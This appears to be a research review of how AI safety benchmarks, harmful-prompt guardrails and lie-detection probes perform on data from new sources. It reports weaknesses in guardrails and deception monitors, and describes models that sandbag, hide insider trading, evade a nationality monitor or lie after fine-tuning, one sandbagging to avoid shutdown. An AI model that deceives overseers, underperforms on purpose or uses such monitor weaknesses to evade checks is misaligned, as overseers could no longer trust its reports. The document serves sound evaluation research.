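Dau and colleagues object that when researchers report results on only some of the archive's datasets, readers can't tell whether the researchers chose those datasets before or after seeing the results. They don't accuse these researchers of cheating, since the choice may have had nothing to do with the results. From about 2006 to 2011, researchers who wanted access to the archive had to promise informally to test on all of it, but some still reported on only a few datasets.

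*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets, then searched for the subsets of datasets that favoured each method. With four datasets, which the paper describes as a common number in published studies, six of the 13 methods could come out best and ten could reach the top three. With three datasets, seven could come out best and twelve could reach the top three. Going from three datasets to six reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but ten methods could still reach the top three. These figures show how much a researcher could improve a method's ranking by choosing datasets selectively, but not how often researchers do so.

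Rankings can also depend on which tasks a benchmark includes, even when a whole field has adopted it. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani et al., 2021) ranked about 55 language models on every possible set of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. The 70 sets produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings. Many of the models were variants of one architecture, so some of the changes in ranking probably reflect small differences in score.

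A shared benchmark at least takes the choice of tests away from individual developers. Dehghani and colleagues contrast this with research on recommender systems, where researchers have more freedom to pick tasks that suit their method, a practice they call "rigging the lottery". For developers who can't run every dataset, *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) proposes selecting a smaller set by an explicit criterion, which is whether it preserves the ranking of the models.

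### How many safety datasets developers have used

In 2024, safety testing resembled the testing of recommender systems more than it resembled SuperGLUE. Röttger and colleagues examined the 29 model releases covering the top 50 entries on a popular leaderboard that July. Developers reported safety measurements for 16 of the releases. Across all 29, they used only 14 of the 144 open datasets, six of them just once. An earlier version of the count, which Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues cite in *HELM Safety*, found 102 published datasets and 12 in use as of March 2024.

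Kaiyom and colleagues also checked which of 24 prominent models had public results on five safety benchmarks. Of the 120 pairs of model and benchmark, 17 had a full result for the current version of the model, and 16 of the models had none.

These numbers don't prove that developers were hiding bad results. Many of the 144 datasets were too new for developers to have used, since 59 came out in 2024. The five that developers used most often dated from 2020 or 2022, which looks more like habit than careful selection. But readers could not rule out selection, particularly because 11 of the 16 releases with safety results relied at least partly on undisclosed data. Developers may have changed their practice since 2024.

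### Safetywashing

A developer can also choose benchmarks on which almost any stronger model would do better. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety. They combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, using the weighted sum that best captured the differences between models. They compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. The correlation can range from −100%, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 100%, when the two are identical.

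| Benchmark (a higher score means safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Questions about social groups, with enough context to answer | 76.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | The same kind of question, without enough context | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

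For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A developer who trains a larger model can therefore expect better results on ETHICS and TruthfulQA without doing any safety work, and can leave out tests of sycophancy, on which the larger model will probably do worse. Röttger and colleagues found TruthfulQA in 8 of the 16 releases with safety results, more than any other dataset, although developers often presented it as a test of capability.

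Developers can also choose which score to report from a single benchmark, such as BBQ. Its ambiguous questions are the real test of bias, and its creators included the disambiguated ones as a comparison. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and other developers have nevertheless used the disambiguated score as a safety result.

An independent dataset does not protect against safetywashing. An outside auditor who chose TruthfulQA would see the same rise in scores as the developer, and the rise would probably appear again on new questions of the same kind. The problem is construct validity, because the score may be measuring general capability.

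A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be relevant to safety. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer for its users in that respect, whatever the reason. The correlation only makes it doubtful that safety work caused the improvement. The correlation may also be weaker among today's leading models, because the 26 models ranged from very small to large and a wide range tends to raise correlations. Ren and colleagues recommend that the creators of new safety benchmarks report the correlation with capability. Developers could also compare a new model with others of similar capability to see whether it is safer.

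## Evidence from classifiers that block harmful prompts

Researchers can measure the source gap most directly with simple detectors of harmful prompts, because these detectors take only minutes to retrain. Researchers can leave out a whole dataset, retrain the detector and test it on that dataset. They can rarely do this with a commercial product.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin assembled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. They cover plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or in the output of software tools. They also include harmless material, such as office email and general questions. Most datasets contribute at most 10,000 prompts. With the two password datasets merged, 17 remain for the test, which has five steps:

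1. Run every prompt through the language model and record its activations at the end of the user's message (4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B).
2. Set one dataset aside, such as the office emails.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the other 16 datasets.
4. Score every prompt in the dataset that was set aside.
5. Repeat this for each dataset, then compute one AUROC from all the scores.

In cross-validation, by contrast, every dataset appears in both training and testing. The two procedures gave very different results on all four language models.

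| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B (Google) | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B (Alibaba) | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B (Alibaba) | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The AUROCs in the last row imply a gap of 16.9 points, which is more than rounding can explain.)

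Part of the gap may come from the fifth step, which mixes scores from 17 probes. A score of 0.3 from one probe may mean the same as 0.6 from another, so mixing them can lower the AUROC even if each probe ranks its own dataset well. But some probes also ranked prompts badly within a single dataset. Among the six datasets with both harmful and harmless prompts, AUROC ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA, a collection of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables.

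Datasets with only one label don't explain the gap either. Fomin repeated the comparison on the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, and found an average gap in accuracy of 12.5 points.

Six datasets have an official test split, so the Llama-3.1-8B results can be compared on each one. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

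| Dataset | Accuracy on its official test split | Accuracy when left out of training | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The type of attack poorly predicts how well a probe will do on a new dataset. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain mainly direct harmful requests, yet the probe caught 90.8% of the first and 42.8% of the second when each was left out of training. Results also vary with the language model. On InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of tools, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

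Leaving out one dataset can still understate the gap if a similar one stays in training. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. In addition, 10.5% of prompts had an exact copy in another dataset. All of these prompts were harmless, so the copies probably made the harmless datasets look easier than they are.

### Features that depend on one dataset

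Activations are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. Fomin therefore trained a second probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as role-play. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active for a typical token.

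To find features that depend on a particular dataset, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full probe with its weight when a dataset was left out. The retention of feature j is

r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

where w_j is the weight with all datasets in training and w_j^(−i) is the weight without dataset i. Suppose a feature has a weight of 4.0 in the full probe, and 3.9, 3.6 and 0.12 when datasets A, B and C are left out in turn. Its retention is 0.12 / 4.0, or 0.03, because nearly all of its weight depends on dataset C. A negative value means that the weight changed sign.

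Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, the share rises from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, so they would have looked like useful signs of an attack to anyone who checked only these rates.

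Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is unrelated to harm, though. Mosscap accounts for six of the shortcuts and is almost the only source of password-extraction attacks in the benchmark. A feature that responds to requests for a secret password could therefore lose its weight when Mosscap is excluded, even though it is a real sign of an attack.

Fomin also removed the shortcuts from the probe, but the average AUROC on the mixed datasets barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features evidently made up for the missing ones, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

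### Why the usual remedies failed

The classifier that named a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy used the autoencoder's features. With the raw activations that the main probe uses, accuracy was 89.1%, still far above the 5.6% expected from guessing among 18 datasets. As a remedy, Fomin tried hiding this information from the probe, along with six other interventions. All except the last were tested on Llama-3.1-8B.

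| Intervention | Change in the left-out score, in points |
|---|---|
| Training the probe so that a second classifier cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to size | −1.0 |
| The same, in inverse proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
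| Balancing harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Switching off the shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

The second intervention, which removed the directions that identify the dataset, is the most informative. It raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions instead changed almost nothing, so the directions that identify the dataset seem to carry information about harm as well. Some overlap is expected because 11 of the benchmark's 17 datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts. A benchmark with both kinds of prompts from every source would test these remedies more fairly. Fomin also tried only a limited range of settings for each remedy.

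### What a probe learns from two datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on two datasets at a time, one harmful and one harmless, with at most 500 prompts from each. These probes failed more severely than Fomin's, and the simpler setup makes it easier to see why.

On a random fifth of the same two datasets, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate with all seven language models. They did far worse on new harmful datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.5% on its own sources but caught 29.0% of HarmBench and 41.7% of AdvBench. Across all seven models and two choices of harmful training data, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of each of these benchmarks. The same probes correctly labelled 79% to 95% of a new harmless dataset, so they seem to have treated most unfamiliar prompts as harmless.

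Wang and colleagues first compared the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases. These classifiers scored between 84% and 100% on data from the sources they were trained on, mostly above 95%. Vocabulary is therefore enough to tell the datasets apart, though this doesn't show that the probes rely on it.

To test the probes directly, the next experiment used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The Llama-3.1-8B probe had been 99.5% accurate on the original AdvBench prompts, but it labelled only 20.6% of the altered versions correctly, so it flagged about four in five harmless prompts as harmful. Accuracy on altered prompts was between 8% and 37% across three models and several pairs of training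 datasets.

GPT-4o then reworded the altered prompts without changing their harmless meaning, and the probe's accuracy rose to 96.0%. Phrasing therefore had a large effect on the probe's label. The experiment would be more convincing if it had included reworded harmful prompts, since rewording might make the probe label any prompt harmless.

The probes also reacted to individual words. They flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest, a dataset of harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

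Wang and colleagues conclude that superficial pattern-matching is inherent to probing. They found much the same failure with other simple classifiers, with activations from earlier layers, and with models without safety training. But they trained all of these probes on equally narrow data. Fomin's probe, trained on 16 other datasets, caught 90.8% of AdvBench, while the best result Wang and colleagues report for AdvBench when it was not in the training data is 46.7%. The setups differ, and Fomin's training data included HarmBench, but training on varied data probably helps a great deal.

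The language models did much better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was safe. Three models classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in four datasets correctly, so they could recognise harm even though the probes did not recover that ability from their activations. But all four were ordinary public datasets, so it is unclear how the models would judge the altered prompts or the alarmingly worded ones in XSTest.

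### Training on four sources and testing on five

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, compared low-compute classifiers based on word counts with larger neural networks. They collected 43,523 prompts from nine public sources. One split divided prompts from all nine sources randomly into training and test sets, and the other used four sources for training and the remaining five for testing.

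The second test set has 3,196 malicious prompts and only 100 harmless ones. Majhi and colleagues mainly report F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. On this set, a system that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.985 out of 1, so the detection rate alone is more informative.

| Classifier | Attacks detected, random split | Attacks detected, new sources |
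|---|---|---|
| Random forest (word and character counts) | 94.1% | 6.0% |
| Support vector machine (word counts) | 95.5% | 27.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3 (neural network) | 95.5% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B (larger neural network) | 97.1% | 66.5% |

The four classifiers score almost the same on the random split, but on prompts from new sources the best detects eleven times as many attacks as the worst. A buyer who saw only the random-split results would reasonably choose the cheapest classifier.

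Part of the drop is probably due to a change of task. The training sources contain many jailbreaks, which wrap a request in role-play or special instructions, whereas test sources such as AdvBench consist of direct harmful requests. A classifier that has learned to recognise these additions may not flag a request without them.

Two better results do not show generalisation. Gemma-2-2B reached an F1 of 0.997 on the five test sources after training on the random split, compared with 0.795 in the source-based test. The random split takes 70% of the prompts from all nine sources, so Gemma had probably trained on many of the test prompts. A smaller network, Mamba-130M, caught 97.5% of the attacks, but its training data apparently came from the same mixture.

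### Released guardrails and Young's new prompts

Tests of released products are harder to interpret because outsiders rarely know exactly what the developers trained on, and because the products have different purposes. Fomin found that Meta's LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. A detector from the security company ProtectAI caught 73.6% of jailbreaks but none of the direct harmful requests. It was built to detect prompt injection, so its failure on direct requests is weak evidence about how well it generalises within its own task.

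A faulty setup can also look like poor generalisation. Majhi and colleagues report an F1 of zero for a small version of LlamaGuard on their five test sources, and attribute it to the categories of harm that LlamaGuard covers. But Fomin measured the 97.4% for a larger version on AdvBench and HarmBench, which are two of those five sources. The zero may therefore come from how Majhi and colleagues ran the model or read its output.

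The largest reported drop in accuracy for a released guardrail comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025). Young tested ten guardrail classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Most of the new prompts present a harmful aim as ordinary business, research or security work. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, so chance could explain Granite's 6.5-point drop but not Qwen3Guard's 57.2-point drop.

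Young suggests that public test prompts may have leaked into the guardrails' training data, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this. A simpler explanation is that the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. The paper's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, including 610 harmless ones, but its stated total is 1,445, including 510 harmless ones. The later error analysis also uses 510. If 510 is right, harmless prompts make up 500 of the 1,300 prompts in the public set (38%) and 10 of the 145 in the new set (7%). A guardrail that lets nearly everything through would then score much lower on the new set, even if it handled each kind of prompt the same way in both sets.

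The paper also gives each guardrail's detection rate over all harmful prompts, which allows a rough correction. The estimates for the new prompts are ranges because the paper does not give separate results for the ten harmless ones.

| Guardrail | All prompts, public | All prompts, new | Harmful only, public (estimate) | Harmful only, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90% | 29–36% |
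| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported 26-point gap almost disappears, so it came from the mix of prompts, but the gaps for the three strongest guardrails remain large.

Contamination could explain those three gaps, but so could the difficulty of the new prompts. The public prompts from JailbreakBench contain openly harmful requests, while the new ones avoid explicit language. Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed and lists this as a possible source of bias. Some of the labels are also debatable. One example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access or information. Young's annotators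 agreed closely with each other, but the developers of Qwen3Guard may define harmful prompts differently.

Another of Young's results suggests that exposure is not the only factor. Across all ten guardrails, the error rate was 9% to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench but 57% on jailbreaks collected from the internet in 2022 and 2023. Those jailbreaks were public too, so prompts can be hard for guardrails even after years online. To separate contamination from difficulty, a researcher could test Qwen3Guard on new prompts as explicit as the ones in JailbreakBench. If it also did badly on those, contamination would become much more plausible.

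Young recommends ranking guardrails by how little their scores drop, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice against new attacks. This criterion is risky because a guardrail that guessed at random would show no drop. Granite's 50% score is also hard to interpret. It explicitly allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts, so in many of the other failures it apparently gave no verdict that Young's software could read. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of labelling it.

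Young also proposes that a guardrail may generalise well if its accuracy hardly changes when the evaluator rewords its instructions. But Qwen3Guard had the largest drop on new prompts, even though its accuracy varied by only one point across seven versions of the instructions, the least of the five models in that experiment.

### Missed attacks with confident scores

A detector is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 30% of the prompts it scores at 0.3 are attacks. Operators depend on calibration when they let low-scoring prompts through and send only the uncertain ones for a second check.

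Majhi and colleagues built a pipeline in which a lightweight classifier decides most cases and prompts that it scores between 0.35 and 0.65 go to Mamba-130M. On the five new sources, the earlier stages missed 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks. Mamba-130M caught only 397 of these, which raised the detection rate from 28% to 40%. Majhi and colleagues describe all 2,307 as confident misses. The 397 must have had uncertain scores to reach Mamba-130M, but most of the missed attacks never reached it.

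The three released detectors of prompt injection that Biswas tested had the same problem, since their missed attacks had average scores close to zero.

The usual measure of calibration can hide large errors on attacks. It groups prompts by score, compares each group's average score with its actual share of attacks, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight. On a test of harmful instructions hidden in documents, one of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 detectors had an error of only 0.062 by this measure, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. The test had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so attacks made up only 7% of it, and 7% of 0.907 is about 0.06.

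Biswas proves that m confidently missed attacks among N prompts add at most m/N to the usual error measure. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, a detector could confidently miss every attack and still have an error of only about 0.001.

Biswas ran the hidden instructions on two open-weight language models and found that the detectors had missed most of those that worked, so these misses were not just mislabeled harmless items. A controlled experiment showed that the detectors responded more to harmful wording than to the presence of a hidden instruction. Wang and colleagues' probes made the opposite error on XSTest, where they flagged harmless prompts because they contained alarming words.

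Adjusting the threshold wouldn't reliably help, since the best one for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 in Fomin's study.

### When the gap is small

Some detectors stay accurate on new data. Fomin's probe lost only 1.2 points on SafeGuard, and this small gap is unlikely to be due to chance because the official test split has more than 2,000 prompts. The 2.5-point gap on Deepset is less certain because its test split has only 116 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points. The probe also labelled at least 92% of prompts correctly on four of the five harmless datasets when they were left out of training, although duplicates may have raised these scores.

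A detector can also withstand one kind of change and fail under another. Majhi and colleagues disguised prompts by swapping letters, adding typing errors and inserting invisible characters. The word-count support vector machine caught 91.2% of the disguised attacks, though it had caught only 27.0% of attacks from new sources. Gemma-2-2B did much better on new sources but caught only 55.7% of disguised attacks.

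The size of the gap is hard to predict from ordinary test scores. On the official test splits, Fomin's probe was more accurate on Mosscap (99.5%) and Enron (99.2%) than on SafeGuard (97.9%). But when the datasets were left out of training, it lost 20 points on Mosscap and 17 on Enron. No malicious prompt in the benchmark had an exact copy in another dataset, so copied attacks don't explain SafeGuard's smaller gap.

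## Evidence from lie detectors and activation probes

A lie detector for a language model scores the model's statements by how likely they are to be lies. It can be an activation probe, a set of follow-up questions to the model, or a second language model that reads the conversation. Developers want to use these detectors to monitor deployed models and to check whether a new model is concealing a goal. Like detectors of malicious prompts, lie detectors often do badly on data from new sources. Their drop in performance is harder to measure, because the text alone doesn't show whether a statement is a lie.

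### Why lies are hard to label

An annotator can label a request for a phishing email by reading it, but to label a lie, they also have to know what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. If developers fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrow set of examples) to claim that the sky is green, the claim is a lie only if the model still believes otherwise. The model might instead have come to believe the claim, or might produce the sentence as a reflex.

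In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They compare reflexive deception to a dog that whines by the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make her believe anything.

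In some cases it is harder to tell whether a model is being deceptive. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications and was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. The monitor did not catch this, but the model may have learned the phrasing as a habit, without planning to deceive.

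Prompts cause two further problems. A model told to play a dishonest character may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so an answer that contradicts an earlier one may still be honest.

Researchers usually try to establish what a model believes separately, for example by asking it the same question in a neutral setting. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because showing that a model believes something it denies is already a form of lie detection. Test sets therefore contain only lies that some method can already expose, and the lies that matter most may be harder to detect.

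### Apollo Research's probes

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. One training set paired each factual statement with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe learned to distinguish the two instructions using the model's activations. The training data included only the start of each statement, such as "The blue whale is the", so the probe could not rely on whether the full statement was true. Another training set consisted of simple roleplaying scenarios.

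The tests used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. In one, the model played a dishonest car salesman. In others, it hid its use of insider tips while trading shares, or sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on an exam by pretending to have forgotten dangerous knowledge. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on these datasets. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

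Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues don't consider this enough for a robust defence. They found that the probe sometimes reacts to deception as a topic when the model has no intent to deceive. The 1% false-positive rate doesn't reflect this weakness, because the chats used to set it had nothing to do with deception.

Cooney and colleagues later found that the released code sets the threshold differently from the described method. The described method averages the token scores within each response and picks a threshold that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled the individual tokens of all responses and took the 99th percentile. When they corrected this, the detection rate on the roleplaying data fell from 96% to 73.2%. Since the correct threshold catches fewer lies, the original one must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. The correction does not affect the AUROC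 values.

### How well the probes transfer

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained Apollo's instruction-based probe on a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, and tested it on ten deception datasets. Three rows below come from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs. The last column shows the best result from probes whose training instructions named a particular type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

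| Dataset | AUROC, Apollo's instructions | AUROC, best instructions for that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, doubling down on known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The original instructions therefore left a large performance gap on most kinds of deception, although shortcuts within each dataset may partly explain the near-perfect scores.

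The last column is too optimistic as a forecast, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best of 23 pairs of instructions after seeing the test results. A single probe they chose using a small validation set averaged 0.721. Even that choice was not fully independent, because the validation samples came from three of the ten datasets.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer only 2.7%. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and use a probe that matches it, although this won't help against a kind nobody anticipated.

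The Convincing Game comes from Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the benchmark as having seven settings and containing lies and honest responses from four open-weight models. In one setting, fine-tuned models answer reading questions wrongly when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a formal greeting. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes another, in which models know the user's gender but deny knowing it. Kretschmar and colleagues found that detectors transferred poorly between types of lie. In many settings, both probes and detectors based on follow-up questions performed close to chance.

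Faulty labels may account for some of these failures. In one setting, models answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers correctly when the request seems harmless. Cooney and colleagues had another language model check the answer key for the responses from Llama-3.3-70B. The checker disagreed with the key for 13% of the responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. The checker makes mistakes too, but manual spot checks found a similarly high error rate in the underlying questions.

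Liars' Bench also inspired a leaderboard for a July 2026 contest in which 19 teams built lie detectors. EleutherAI, a research group, took part. A detector tuned on such a leaderboard will need to be tested on an independent dataset.

In a smaller replication posted on an online forum, a researcher trained a probe on each of three Apollo datasets (roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging) and tested it on the other two, using five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 over the 30 cross-dataset tests. Only 11 of the 30 results were below 0.5, which is chance, but some were far enough below it to pull the average under 0.5. Probes trained on roleplaying scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, so they usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones.

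The replication did not test the 70-billion-parameter model, so it does not contradict Apollo's results for that model. The small models also processed answers written by the large one, so their activations may contain little information about any intention to deceive. The data also differ in format, with free conversations for roleplaying and multiple-choice answers for sandbagging.

The reversal seems to depend on details of the method. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) also trained probes on Apollo's roleplaying data, using Llama-3.1-8B. It reports an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, while the forum replication found 0.157 with the same model. The two tests used different layers and processed the activations differently.

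### Training on half the kinds of lie

A possible reason for the poor transfer is that many detectors learn from text that the model did not generate itself. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this explanation in a project for two research programmes, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings, and most of the lies were the models' own. The settings included:

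- **Factual lies.** A model in the role of a family's publicist denies a conviction that it confirms when asked neutrally.
- **Sandbagging.** A chess model picks a bad move after reading that its developers will shut it down if its rating gets too high.
- **Unfaithful explanations.** Earlier examples teach the model that a star marks the right answer. It then picks a starred wrong answer and justifies the choice without mentioning the star.
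- **Sycophancy.** A model drops its own answer to agree with the user.

Hopkins and colleagues labeled lies by asking the model a neutral question, asking it again under pressure, and checking whether the two answers contradicted each other. OpenAI's GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with access to the correct answers.

Researchers fine-tuned models from the Gemma-3 family to read a conversation and answer whether it contained a lie. They trained on half the types of lie and held out the other half for testing, with equal numbers of lies and truths. On the trained types, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the held-out types, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Further training didn't close the gap, so using the models' own lies had not solved the problem of detecting new types of lie.

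Detectors transferred better between lies that looked similar. Training on cases where a model denied that it could draw with text characters helped them detect sandbagging at chess, where the model also claims to be unable to do something. Training on factual lies did not help with roleplay, and detectors trained on other kinds of lies almost never caught sandbagging.

Combining more datasets in training did not improve results on new types either. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples and did not carry over. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that probes trained on varied writing styles reached an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen. This appears to conflict with the findings of Hopkins and colleagues, but they varied the kind of lie while Kumar varied the style of the text, and variety in one may not help with the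 other.

Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, did well without fine-tuning. When Hopkins and colleagues asked it whether a conversation contained a lie, its AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99. Models generally did better when asked about another AI's answer than about their own. Fine-tuning Qwen3-235B gave inconclusive results, partly because it had little room to improve.

The high score warrants some caution because GPT-5 supplied the labels. Two large language models that read the same conversation may agree for reasons that have little to do with what the first model believed. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all 10 sycophancy cases but only 6 of 10 cases from games. These figures are very rough because there were so few examples.

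### Three explanations for the failure

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In the star example, one process may pick the starred option while another uses the content of the question to write a plausible reason. If so, asking the model whether it lied or training it to confess would be pointless. The better results for questions about another AI fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler explanation that a model playing a role avoids breaking character.

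Some of the labelled lies may also be reflexes of the kind Smith and colleagues describe. A model with little confidence in its answer may change it at random when the user disagrees, and a label based only on the change would count this as sycophancy. GPT-5 changed about 25% of all labels when it reviewed them, and 46% of the labels for self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently because it believes it wrote the message. A detector trained on unreliable labels may learn to recognise agreement rather than lying.

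The remaining possibility is that the prompt changed the model's beliefs. A model playing a company spokesman may, within that role, hold the company's view of a product recall. Its answer would then not be a lie, and a detector trained to flag it would learn to detect the change of context. This could explain why factual lies and roleplay transferred so badly.

If the detectors are learning superficial patterns from valid labels, better training methods might help. If many of the labels are wrong, a low score on new types may partly reflect errors in the test, and no detector could do well on all of them. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. It also covered only artificial settings and one method of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

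### Models trained to hide a belief

Cooney and colleagues tried to obtain better labels by training models whose hidden beliefs could be checked. They compared these with Varied Deception, which contains about 5,000 answers to trivia questions from a model told either to be honest or to lie. It includes only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

The study tested four detectors on these prompted lies, using 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The first was an Apollo-style probe. The second, a new one called the Did-You-Lie probe, reads the model's activations as it answers yes or no when asked whether it lied. The third asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its answer and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of yes and no. The fourth uses GPT-5.5 Pro to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that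 some models write out before they answer. All four worked better on more capable models, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to lie, starting from two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters each. Some believed that the user was a woman and denied knowing it. Others deliberately failed mathematics questions written in English. The researchers instructed the model to behave this way, collected its responses, removed the instructions and fine-tuned the model on the edited responses. They discarded responses whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

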